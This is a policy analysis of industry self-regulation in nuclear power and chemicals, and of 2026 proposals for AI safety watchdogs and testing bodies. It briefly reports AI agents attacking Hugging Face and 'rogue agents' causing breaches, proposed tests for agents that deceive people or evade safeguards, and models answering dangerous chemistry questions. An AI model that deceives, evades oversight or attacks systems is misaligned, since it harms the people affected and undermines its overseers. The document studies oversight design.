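INPO's oversight didn't prevent serious corrosion in the reactor vessel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, discovered in 2002. The plant's owner was an INPO member, and both INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had been visiting the plant. INPO blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety culture and made every American plant respond to its recommendations. INPO's good reputation rests mostly on the judgement of people who have worked with it or studied it closely. They may well be right, but nobody has tested that judgement the way economists have tested Responsible Care.

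### Responsible Care's codes

Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a well-run firm could do little about this alone. Jennifer Nash finds that trade associations impose such codes only in industries that the public regards as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

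The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. The codes specified what activities companies had to carry out, but not what results they had to achieve. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less office paper.

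Each company graded its own progress once a year and its chief executive signed the form, but no outside check was required. The association could in theory expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had. One of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law partly explains the lack of sanctions, since it often restricts how far competitors can penalise one another for breaking a collective agreement.

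Scholars disagreed about whether such a programme could work. Optimists expected laggards to feel embarrassed in front of their peers, managers to absorb new values, and companies to copy each other's better methods. Pessimists expected poor performers to join for the reputation and then do little. They also worried that the public would find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones once both had signed the same code.

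### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox tested this with the Toxics Release Inventory, the federal database of emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the companies were members of Responsible Care in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and had about a third of the plants.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so the researchers weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity. A plant's total emissions in a given year were

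E = Σ w × e

where e is the number of pounds of a chemical that the plant released and w is that chemical's weight. They took the weights from the federal rules on spills. A company must report a spill of a single pound of arsenic, but of isopropyl alcohol only from 5,000 pounds, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much.

They then estimated E*, the emissions expected from a plant of that size in that branch of the industry in that year. The gap between E and E* shows whether a plant is dirty or clean for its type. A company's score is the average gap across its plants, with more weight for the bigger ones. They mainly asked whether members' scores improved faster than other companies'.

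In King and Lenox's basic analysis, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. King and Lenox also split the period at 1990 and found that non-members cut their emissions faster after the program began, while members continued at about their old pace. The industry as a whole reduced its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade, so members were getting cleaner too, but joining did not make them improve any faster.

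The weakness of this comparison is that companies chose whether to join. In 1990 the members were bigger and better known than other chemical companies, and dirtier for their size and type of business. Companies with old plants, which are hard to clean up, might have joined because they needed the good name or other firms' advice. They would then improve slowly, and the programme would look useless even if it had helped them. Other companies might have joined to get credit for emissions cuts they had already decided to make, which would make the programme look better than it is.

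King and Lenox dealt with this by comparing each company or plant only with itself over time. That removes the effect of any permanent difference between members and non-members, such as a dirtier type of plant. The harmful effect was then no longer statistically significant. But this method uses evidence only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. They were therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care did harm, and more confident that it had done no good.

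Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies over a longer period, from 1988 to 2001. They accounted for companies' choice to join by using instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect the pollution of the plant under study.

An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. Dow Chemical might come under local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, which would make joining Responsible Care cheaper or more useful for the company. Its Louisiana plant would then also belong to a member, for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. If many plants are in this position, their emissions show the effect of membership itself. The method fails if Dow installs cleaner technology in Louisiana that it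 developed for New Jersey. The researchers ran statistical checks for this and found no sign of it, though no check can rule it out. They also used whether a company belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, and how common membership was in its branch of the industry.

In the published version, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4 percent a year, so joining cancelled out roughly four years of progress. The earlier draft, which covered 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a plausible range from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The estimate of harm therefore depends a good deal on the sample and the measure, but neither version shows a sizeable benefit.

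The draft also criticises King and Lenox's data. They estimated the size of plants in earlier years partly from the production changes that plants reported, and plants reported these inconsistently. A plant whose output fell by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

The result that conflicts most with these findings comes from the same two economists. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* examines accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. It found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of nearly 70 percent. Matching members with similar non-members reduced the estimated benefit to about 0.7 accidents per 100 plants.

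Responsible Care may thus have improved safety while failing to reduce pollution. The likely reason is that an explosion injures a company's own workers and stops production, whereas people outside the plant breathe most of the emissions. Companies may need little policing to follow good advice when ignoring it would hurt them. This would also fit INPO's record, since an unplanned shutdown is expensive for a utility.

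### Outside auditors from 2005

The chemical association did tighten the programme, as *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes. In 1996 it added a voluntary peer review, which checked whether a company had suitable management systems but did not cover its emissions or compliance with the law. By 2002 government rules covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the codes by then added little to what the law required. The association announced a redesign that year. When the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported Lenox's findings, the association replied that it had already replaced the old codes and introduced a security programme with third-party checks.

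From 2005 every member had to get a certificate from an independent, accredited auditing firm. The auditors visited the company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Members had until the end of 2007 to get their first certificate and had to renew it every three years.

King thought this was the right direction. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he argues that successful programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and that they also need pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

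The later evidence is less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory. They found no statistically significant average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, found the same for accidents. Neither result rules out a small benefit.

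Certification may have failed because auditors confirmed only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and tracking progress towards them. A company with modest goals could pass if its system was in order. It is also unclear what consequences a company faced for a bad audit, since the association had no record of expelling anyone for breaking the codes. An AI developer's external audit could have a similar weakness if the auditor checks only that safety procedures exist.

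### Why INPO's secrecy may not have mattered

The usual argument for keeping findings confidential is that people admit mistakes more readily when the admission won't end up in a newspaper or a lawsuit. INPO's members agree to keep its documents out of litigation as far as they can. Critics usually object that a company can ignore findings that nobody else knows about. INPO's members couldn't count on this secrecy, because the insurer and the regulator could both read the reports. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can impose sanctions, and they name the NRC as an example.

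The insurer, NEIL, is a plausible part of the explanation, but there is little direct evidence for it. The claim that a suspended utility would lose its insurance comes from INPO, which has never suspended one, and no study has separated NEIL's influence from other factors. NEIL is also not fully an outsider, since the same utilities own it. But it has a strong reason to take bad reports seriously, because the other members share the cost when one has an accident.

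The evidence for the regulator's role is better, and includes one reactor that the NRC shut down after seeing INPO's assessment. But when GAO asked NRC staff how they had used INPO's evaluations in their oversight, they couldn't think of any examples. The NRC seems to have mattered mainly through the threat that it would act.

A powerful regulator can't fully explain the difference between INPO and Responsible Care, because the chemical industry had one too. Throughout the years when Responsible Care did so little to reduce pollution, the Environmental Protection Agency could inspect and fine chemical companies, and it published their emissions. But Responsible Care had no independent findings to give the agency, because its members assessed themselves. At INPO, outsiders inspected each utility and their findings went to someone with power over it.

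King and Lenox report two further differences that Rees identified. INPO had far fewer members than Responsible Care, and regulation limited competition between utilities. There are also few leading AI developers, but they compete fiercely, so each would have a lot to gain commercially from a rival's bad safety report. This makes it harder to copy INPO's practice of having companies inspect one another.

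Secrecy also kept safety information from the public. GAO found that in the two years before its review, the NRC issued about 180 public safety notices but decided about a dozen times not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One of the unissued notices concerned a type of relief valve that had been set wrongly at three plants, which could have made it harder to shut a reactor down safely. Reports of the individual events were still public, but people living near other plants had no way of knowing that the NRC thought the problem might be more general. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had sent out.

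The public also has to trust that INPO does its work well, and the government now relies on INPO more. The NRC plans to reduce its own inspections of power plants, and Camacho reports that Nieh justified this by saying the industry's safety culture is extremely robust. In 1982, the agency similarly cut back one kind of special inspection because INPO was carrying out similar evaluations. If INPO's confidential findings are effective because of the NRC's presence, the agency is weakening the arrangement by inspecting less, and outsiders can't read the reports that would show whether safety is suffering.

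INPO is also having trouble recruiting newcomers. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's supplier programme by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework without knowing how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. The established utilities joined because they believed one accident could ruin them all. Start-ups that have never run a reactor may not share that belief, and they are not required to join.

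INPO is therefore a precedent for confidential findings, but a limited one. It publishes most of its operating terms, including who sits on its board, how it sets its dues, what happens to a member that won't cooperate, and which outsiders may see an evaluation. An AI watchdog could likewise keep its report on an unreleased model private, which may be necessary if the report describes how to misuse the model. But the body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly planning would have no government oversight. To rely on INPO's example, it would have to name someone outside the three companies who can read its findings and make a developer act on them.

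## The Hassabis proposal and the federal plan that stalled

A federal regulator that could shut down reactors backed INPO, and Demis Hassabis wanted an AI watchdog to have federal backing too. He published his plan on 14 July 2026. The Trump administration worked on a similar plan over the summer, but by mid-September Trump had declined to create such a body. The administration kept its draft private, so outsiders can check only Hassabis's plan term by term.

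### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis would sort models by benchmarks, which are standardised tests of what a model can do. His Standards Body would choose the benchmarks, set thresholds and update both as models improve. A model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class" and its developer as a "Frontier Lab". Weaker models, such as those from start-ups or universities, would be exempt. The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish technical details of their models, protect their networks, vet key staff and pay for safety research.

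At first, the labs would share models with the body voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". That wording sets a maximum, so a lab that handed over its model two days before launch would still comply. *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn's (2026) assessment for Fortune, gives the period as "at least 30 days", which would be a much stronger term.

The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also test whether AI agents try to deceive people or get around their safeguards. AI labs would help design the first tests, and the body would revise them perhaps every quarter. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret so that developers couldn't tune a model to pass. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help where national security was involved.

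Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or by when. If the labs had a say, they could keep the scheme voluntary for years. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said he understood the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but that it needed "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory one.

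The body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the labs "if deemed necessary". The essay again does not specify who would decide this. The omission matters legally as well as practically, given the antitrust risk that Holland & Knight raised.

Set against the eight features that an outsider needs to know, the essay looks like this:

| Feature | What the essay provides | What is missing |
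|---|---|---|
| Members | Sketched: developers above a benchmark threshold | The thresholds, and any rule on leaving |
| Mandate | Stated: the main risks to test, and which models are exempt | What counts as a pass |
| Money | Sketched: "likely mostly" from industry | Amounts, each firm's share, and whether a firm can stop paying |
| Board | Sketched: includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Number of seats, and who appoints and removes members |
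| Access | Sketched: voluntary, up to 30 days before release | Models used only in-house, company records and staff |
| Incident channel | Absent: labs would only help fix critical flaws found after release | Recipient, deadline and rule on publication |
| Sanctions | Sketched: later, no US release for a model that fails | Penalties in the voluntary stage, and any right of appeal |
| Publication | Absent for the body's own findings | What the public could read |

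Hassabis gave Axios a few more details. He wanted a majority of the board to be independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Industry, government and open-source developers would have seats too. He hoped the body would be running before the end of 2026.

### The June executive order

The government already had a voluntary review scheme when Hassabis published his essay. Trump had planned to sign an order creating one on 21 May, with executives from the leading labs present, but called it off that day. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, had spoken to him in the hours before he cancelled. Görgen (2026) writes in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* that the leaked draft gave the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires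 convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work as a licensing system in practice, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory.

Trump signed a slimmer version on 2 June. The text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

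1. The departments develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

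The order's 30 days count back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release, while Hassabis's count back from "release", apparently to the public. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

A further clause says that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models, so the administration could not have used that part as the legal basis for Hassabis's compulsory stage. The clause doesn't stop Congress from passing a law.

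Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down" and said that a purely voluntary regime would put banks and national security at risk. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that it struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). He said the only change from the earlier draft was a tighter deadline for setting up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. His claim is hard to reconcile with Görgen's account, in which the access period also shrank from 90 days to 30.

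The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, linked the announcement to that summer's breaches by rogue agents. But Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the White House did not release the document, the measures it would use or a start date. Keeping the tests secret makes sense, since a published test of hacking ability would be easier to game. It's harder to see why the start date or the rules on access needed to be secret.

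### What the government's testing centre already does

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests frontier models and their safeguards. According to EY, the administration announced on 5 May, four weeks before the order, that several leading developers had voluntarily agreed to give CAISI access to models before release. CAISI cannot block a model. After Trump told agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

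The centre also helps to develop tests. In October Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, released a chemistry benchmark built with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions whose answers could serve either harmless or dangerous purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. When models recognised a question as potentially dangerous, they usually still answered it. Scale says it keeps the data private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Hassabis wants his proposed body to eventually keep its test data private too.

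CAISI could in principle supply the expertise for a new watchdog, but reports from the past year raise doubts about its leadership, independence and funding. Kahn reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had replaced its first choice because he once worked for Anthropic. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had begun informally receiving staff reports, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, an unsigned summary that appears to draw on the same reporting, puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year and says that the centre stopped publishing assessments in August. If the budget figure is right, it would pay for about ten engineers at the salaries Thomas cites, with nothing left for computing.

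### The Treasury plan and the draft order

The plan Bloomberg reported in July would have gone further than the June order by creating a new organisation. According to the syndicated version, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Bessent helped develop a proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it, but Trump had not yet seen it. Banks, which worried about AI-assisted hacking, and AI companies, which disliked the government's improvised interventions, would both have helped set safety standards.

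Bloomberg judged the plan closer to the June order's light approach than to the export controls the government had just imposed on Anthropic. It was unclear how the reported plan would fit with that order. The NSA already had the job of deciding which models' hacking abilities were dangerous enough to qualify them for review, and a new body under the SEC might have duplicated that work or taken it over.

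In August the administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation covering companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* cited two people who had seen the draft. On 28 August, Hess (2026) described the planned organisation in *US still pinning down AI approach* as a public-private body that would supervise model releases, and also reported that progress had stalled.

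The Wall Street Journal gives the fullest account of why, in an article Hindustan Times republished as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Many executives supported the idea, but Zuckerberg, Musk and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia each told Trump they did not. They worried about who would sit on the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump didn't agree to set it up. In July, Musk had called Hassabis's plan "a thoughtful framework overall", and even Sacks had seen merit in it, so early praise did not reliably predict support for an actual order.

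The opponents had commercial interests, since Meta and Musk's xAI compete with the three labs. But they also had some reason to worry that their rivals would control the board, because Hassabis had not said who would appoint it. Published terms might not have changed their minds, but would have made the objection easier to test.

After the cancelled signing in May, Lawfare argued that voluntary review was "the ceiling" of this administration's policy on frontier AI. Trump's decision in August or September fits that reading. The White House then turned to a voluntary accord with six companies. On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The report could revive the plan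 for a watchdog, though the law firm sees the administration moving towards lighter regulation.

### Design advice from the Council on Foreign Relations

While the plan was still under consideration, Vinh Nguyen and colleagues tried to influence its design in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. Nguyen had been the NSA's chief AI officer, and his co-author Elham Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They thought that a body modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but that its success would depend on terms nobody had settled.

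They also give advice on secrecy. A test of a frontier model might show how to carry out an attack, whereas a FINRA examination has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. Access to every lab's unreleased models would also make the watchdog a prime target for spies. They propose three levels of disclosure: public ratings, findings that only the lab sees, and classified details of dangerous capabilities. A small group with security clearances would pass on intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write the tests. They want these rules in place before the first classified finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without set limits. Hassabis's essay needs similar rules, since it has none on publication.

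They also acknowledge that the tests are poor. Models soon score near the maximum on a benchmark, and evaluators then learn little from it. Test results often lack uncertainty estimates. A certificate for one model on one date loses its value when the developer changes the model. They would therefore certify a developer's safety processes and its continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional.

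That advice could lead an AI watchdog to certify only processes, which may not improve safety. When the chemical industry's auditors certified management systems, researchers found no significant effect on emissions or accidents. The watchdog would therefore have to keep testing the models too. Nguyen and colleagues do want outside evaluations by organisations such as RAND, which does defence research, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which works on civil rights.

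They would reserve board seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They note that FINRA's majority of public governors has not ended concern about its independence, because those governors can have conflicts of interest that change over time. They also want stable careers for evaluators and conflict-of-interest rules, so that people don't treat the job as a stop on the way to an AI company. Funding is the weakest part of the design, because they don't say who would provide the non-industry money for the safety specifications.

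Kahn was less confident that FINRA was a good model. FINRA can label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", but it applied the label to no firm in the first year. Kahn cited SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits and found at least 13 firms that it thought qualified. That count isn't conclusive, because SLCG works for parties in disputes with brokers and used only public records. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has also said that some large firms find an occasional fine cheaper than compliance. Kahn still concluded that Hassabis's plan might be the closest thing to AI regulation that the current administration would accept.

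### Objections and replies

**Thirty days may be too short.** Nguyen and colleagues point out that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, so nobody knows how long a thorough review would take. Khan raises a related problem with a different framework, which would let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. The review would then constrain developers only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to finish on time. Hassabis's compulsory stage might avoid this, because a model would have to pass, but he doesn't say what happens if the 30 days run out first. In Hassabis's defence, Trump had already cancelled an order with a 90-day period, and a long wait would delay useful models. A watchdog could make better use of a short window by testing early versions during training, but this would require access to internal models, which his essay leaves out.

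**Risks can appear after release.** Users find new ways around safeguards, and developers update their models. To address this, Hassabis would revise the tests regularly and have labs work with the body on "critical post-release vulnerabilities". But his essay does not give the body power to make a developer withdraw a model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the files needed to run them, and a recall would not remove the copies people already have. For these models, the body would have to rely almost entirely on the review before release.

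**The body might leave out open-weight and foreign developers, or shut them out of the market.** Hassabis's proposed rules would apply to all frontier models, open or closed, from any country. But while review is voluntary, a Chinese developer has little reason to submit a model to an American body. Three days after his essay, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive American models. Once review became compulsory, a foreign developer that wanted American customers would have to pass it. Kahn thinks other countries might then rely on the results, as many do with American drug approvals, but a government building a model for its own military could ignore them.

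The opposite worry is that the compulsory test would favour the large American labs that helped to write it. Hassabis proposes giving open-source developers seats on the board and exempting weaker models. Whether that is enough depends on how many seats they get and what a model must do to pass.

**The SEC knows little about AI.** It supervises brokers and exchanges, which doesn't prepare it to judge a test for biological risk. The SEC wouldn't have to run the tests, because the new body would hire experts for that. It could check that the body made rules openly and treated companies fairly, as it has done with FINRA for decades. But the SEC would struggle to tell when the body had made a safety test too easy, because it can't judge the test itself. The SEC has also been slow, taking almost four years over Eric Smith's appeal against FINRA.

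Congress has put self-regulatory organisations for futures trading, the power grid and horse racing under agencies other than the SEC, so Kahn overstates when he calls the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies and oversee them. The SEC's authority over FINRA comes from a securities law, so a compulsory AI body would probably need a new law whichever agency supervised it. Congress could then choose an agency with more technical knowledge, or have a properly funded CAISI advise the SEC.

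### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei's plan for an aviation-style regulator would give a public agency the final decision on releases from the start. Hassabis's plan would reach a similar point later, when models would have to pass an assessment before release in the United States. A private body could not keep a model off the market by itself, so his plan would eventually need the government to enforce the body's decisions.

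The two plans differ more in how they begin. Hassabis's body could start work as soon as some labs agreed to share their models, and it could improve its tests before anyone's product depended on them, but taking part might never become compulsory. Amodei's agency could not start until Congress passed a law. It would then have real power from its first day, but it would have to use the same immature tests to decide whether a company could sell its model.

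## The Standards Authority for Frontier AI planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

After Trump declined to create a federal watchdog, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which had wanted one, kept working on their own version. It is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Almost everything known about it comes from unnamed people who spoke to one publication. As of early December 2026, the companies had published no charter, and there was no reliable evidence that SAFA had launched.

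### What OpenAI confirmed and what unnamed people said

The plan became public on 13 September, when The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been in talks before Amodei's 12 September essay called for AI companies to coordinate. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed part of this, saying it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that came from Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* (2026) described the companies as "considering" a self-regulatory body. Neither the Straits Times report nor the CNA report includes a name, a launch date or any rules for the body.

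Those details came on 24 September, when The Information reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* gives a fuller account of that reporting. According to this account, the body would:

- support outside organisations that test models before release
- write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
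- define how the labs' voluntary safety commitments should work in practice
- set qualifications for the independent auditors who evaluate models and labs.

The third task could matter more than it seems to, because a common definition would let outsiders tell whether a developer had broken its promise. At present, a developer that promises to hold back a model until its safeguards are "adequate" decides for itself what "adequate" means.

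The companies' working group had not agreed whether the body should test models itself. Some members thought CAISI, the government's testing centre, lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly, and wanted the new body to run additional evaluations.

The group had also discussed who might lead it. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg were on a shortlist for chair. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. None of these people had publicly accepted a job, and some may not have known they were being considered.

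According to the same account, the companies dropped federal oversight, at least for now, because the White House had told them to find consensus in the industry before the government became involved. Some of the companies' representatives still hoped for a relationship with the government later.

The many outlets that repeated this story all relied on The Information, so their coverage does not corroborate it. Stan noted that her publication had not verified the report. The three companies did not immediately respond to questions about it from Stocktwits, a site for investors.

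### Conflicting reports of a launch

Archyde, a news aggregator, reported in early October that the companies had formally announced the body and published its test protocols. No first-hand source confirms this, and no announcement, charter or protocol from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic had been found by early December.

The timing is also doubtful, because in late September the working group was still arguing over whether the body should test models. It would have had to settle that and finish the protocols within about two weeks. Archyde may have confused the plan with the White House accord that the companies signed on 29 September, but that is only a guess.

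Later articles suggest that the Standards Authority was still a plan and had not launched. On 2 December, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) listed a FINRA-style body among the ideas that people had "floated". Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from the same day, found "no new laws, no real enforcement" eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. This evidence is indirect, since neither article set out to check on the Standards Authority. Still, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are so closely watched that they could hardly launch a watchdog without a press release or a website.

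The Standards Authority was therefore still a plan in early December. The companies weren't late, because their target runs into early 2027.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The three companies already belong to an industry safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, which they founded with Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its members support it financially. In October 2023, the four founders and several philanthropic donors announced a fund of more than $10 million for independent safety research.

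The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as how to test a model for dangerous capabilities and how outsiders could assess a developer's safety measures. The publications show what the companies regard as good practice, but members don't have to follow them.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats from people who might misuse the models, and worrying new capabilities. A company that discovers a way around its own safeguards can warn the others before an attacker uses it against them. INPO passes on similar warnings among nuclear plants. Unlike INPO, the Forum doesn't inspect its members, and it has published no penalty for a member that ignores its advice or keeps a problem to itself.

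OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, even though OpenAI was a founding member of the Forum. The Forum had no inspectors who could have examined OpenAI's test environment beforehand. It is hard to say whether the information-sharing agreement helped afterwards, because most of what members share under it is confidential.

### What a new body would add

The table compares the reported plan with the Forum. None of the three companies has published text on any of these terms for the Standards Authority.

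| Term | Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three companies are planning it; nothing on who else could join or how a member could leave | Six companies by the end of 2024 |
| Mandate | Standards for testing, incident reports, auditors and voluntary commitments; nothing on which models it covers | Research, good practice and information-sharing |
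| Money | Nothing reported | Member companies pay |
| Board | Possible leaders named; nothing on seats, appointment or removal | Member companies lead it |
| Access | Depends partly on whether the body tests models | The Forum doesn't test members' models |
| Incident rules | Guidelines planned; no recipient, deadline or rule on publication | Members share information with one another |
| Auditor qualification | Planned; no criteria | Advice on outside assessments, but no accreditation |
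| Sanctions | Not set out | None published |

If the Standards Authority only writes guidelines, it will add little to what the Forum already publishes. Its work on auditors would be newer, but accounts of that work differ. Asianet Newsable reports that the body would set qualifications for auditors, while Stan mentions standards for certifying them. Publishing qualifications would leave others to judge whether an auditor meets them, but if the body grants certificates, it can also refuse them, which would give three AI companies a say in who may audit AI companies.

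The Standards Authority's charter would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules that say when an adviser must stay out of a decision. METR already evaluates frontier models and would be an obvious candidate to audit developers. If Barnes advised the Standards Authority while running METR, she could help write the qualifications that her own organisation had to meet. Christiano would advise a body overseeing OpenAI while he sat on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Both know the field well, and excluding everyone with such ties would leave the watchdog with few experts.

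Whether the body tests models would also affect its cost and what it could demand. A body that only writes standards could manage with a small staff, but one that tests models needs engineers, computing power and early access to every member's systems. In July Hassabis wrote that funding would have to be "substantial" for those reasons. With only three members, the body would depend heavily on each of them.

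If the body leaves testing to others, its standards must still specify what access developers have to give the testers. A possible starting point is Anthropic's commitment in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access that covers the training process as well as finished models. Amodei said in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. If the Standards Authority's charter included the same term, it would cover internal models too.

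A published charter might let the government help enforce the Standards Authority's rules indirectly. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues, about the White House accord, that a company that breaks a public promise may give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) grounds to act against it. The FTC can treat a false promise to customers as deception, and the same reasoning could apply to a developer that falsely claims to follow the Standards Authority's rules. This would work only if the rules were public and clear enough to show when a company has broken them, and if the FTC chose to bring a case.

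The new body would also be one of several groups setting standards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which is to turn international standards into practical criteria for outside assessors. In November, OpenAI, Anthropic and eight other AI companies backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", along with Canada and five other countries. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the signatories agreed to develop and follow common technical standards and to allow some independent testing. Google had not signed. Auditors could soon have several sets of standards to choose from, and an AI company that chose its own auditor might prefer one that used the easiest set.

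### The antitrust risk

Competitors take a legal risk when they agree on how to run their businesses. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal per se, which means a company can't defend them by pointing to their good effects. Price-fixing is the usual example, and an agreement to limit output can fall under the same rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

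A common test for biological risk would probably come under the rule of reason, because it leaves each company free to decide what to build and charge, and customers benefit from comparable results. An agreement to slow down development is much riskier under antitrust law. An article in Lawfare argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure the industry could take, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

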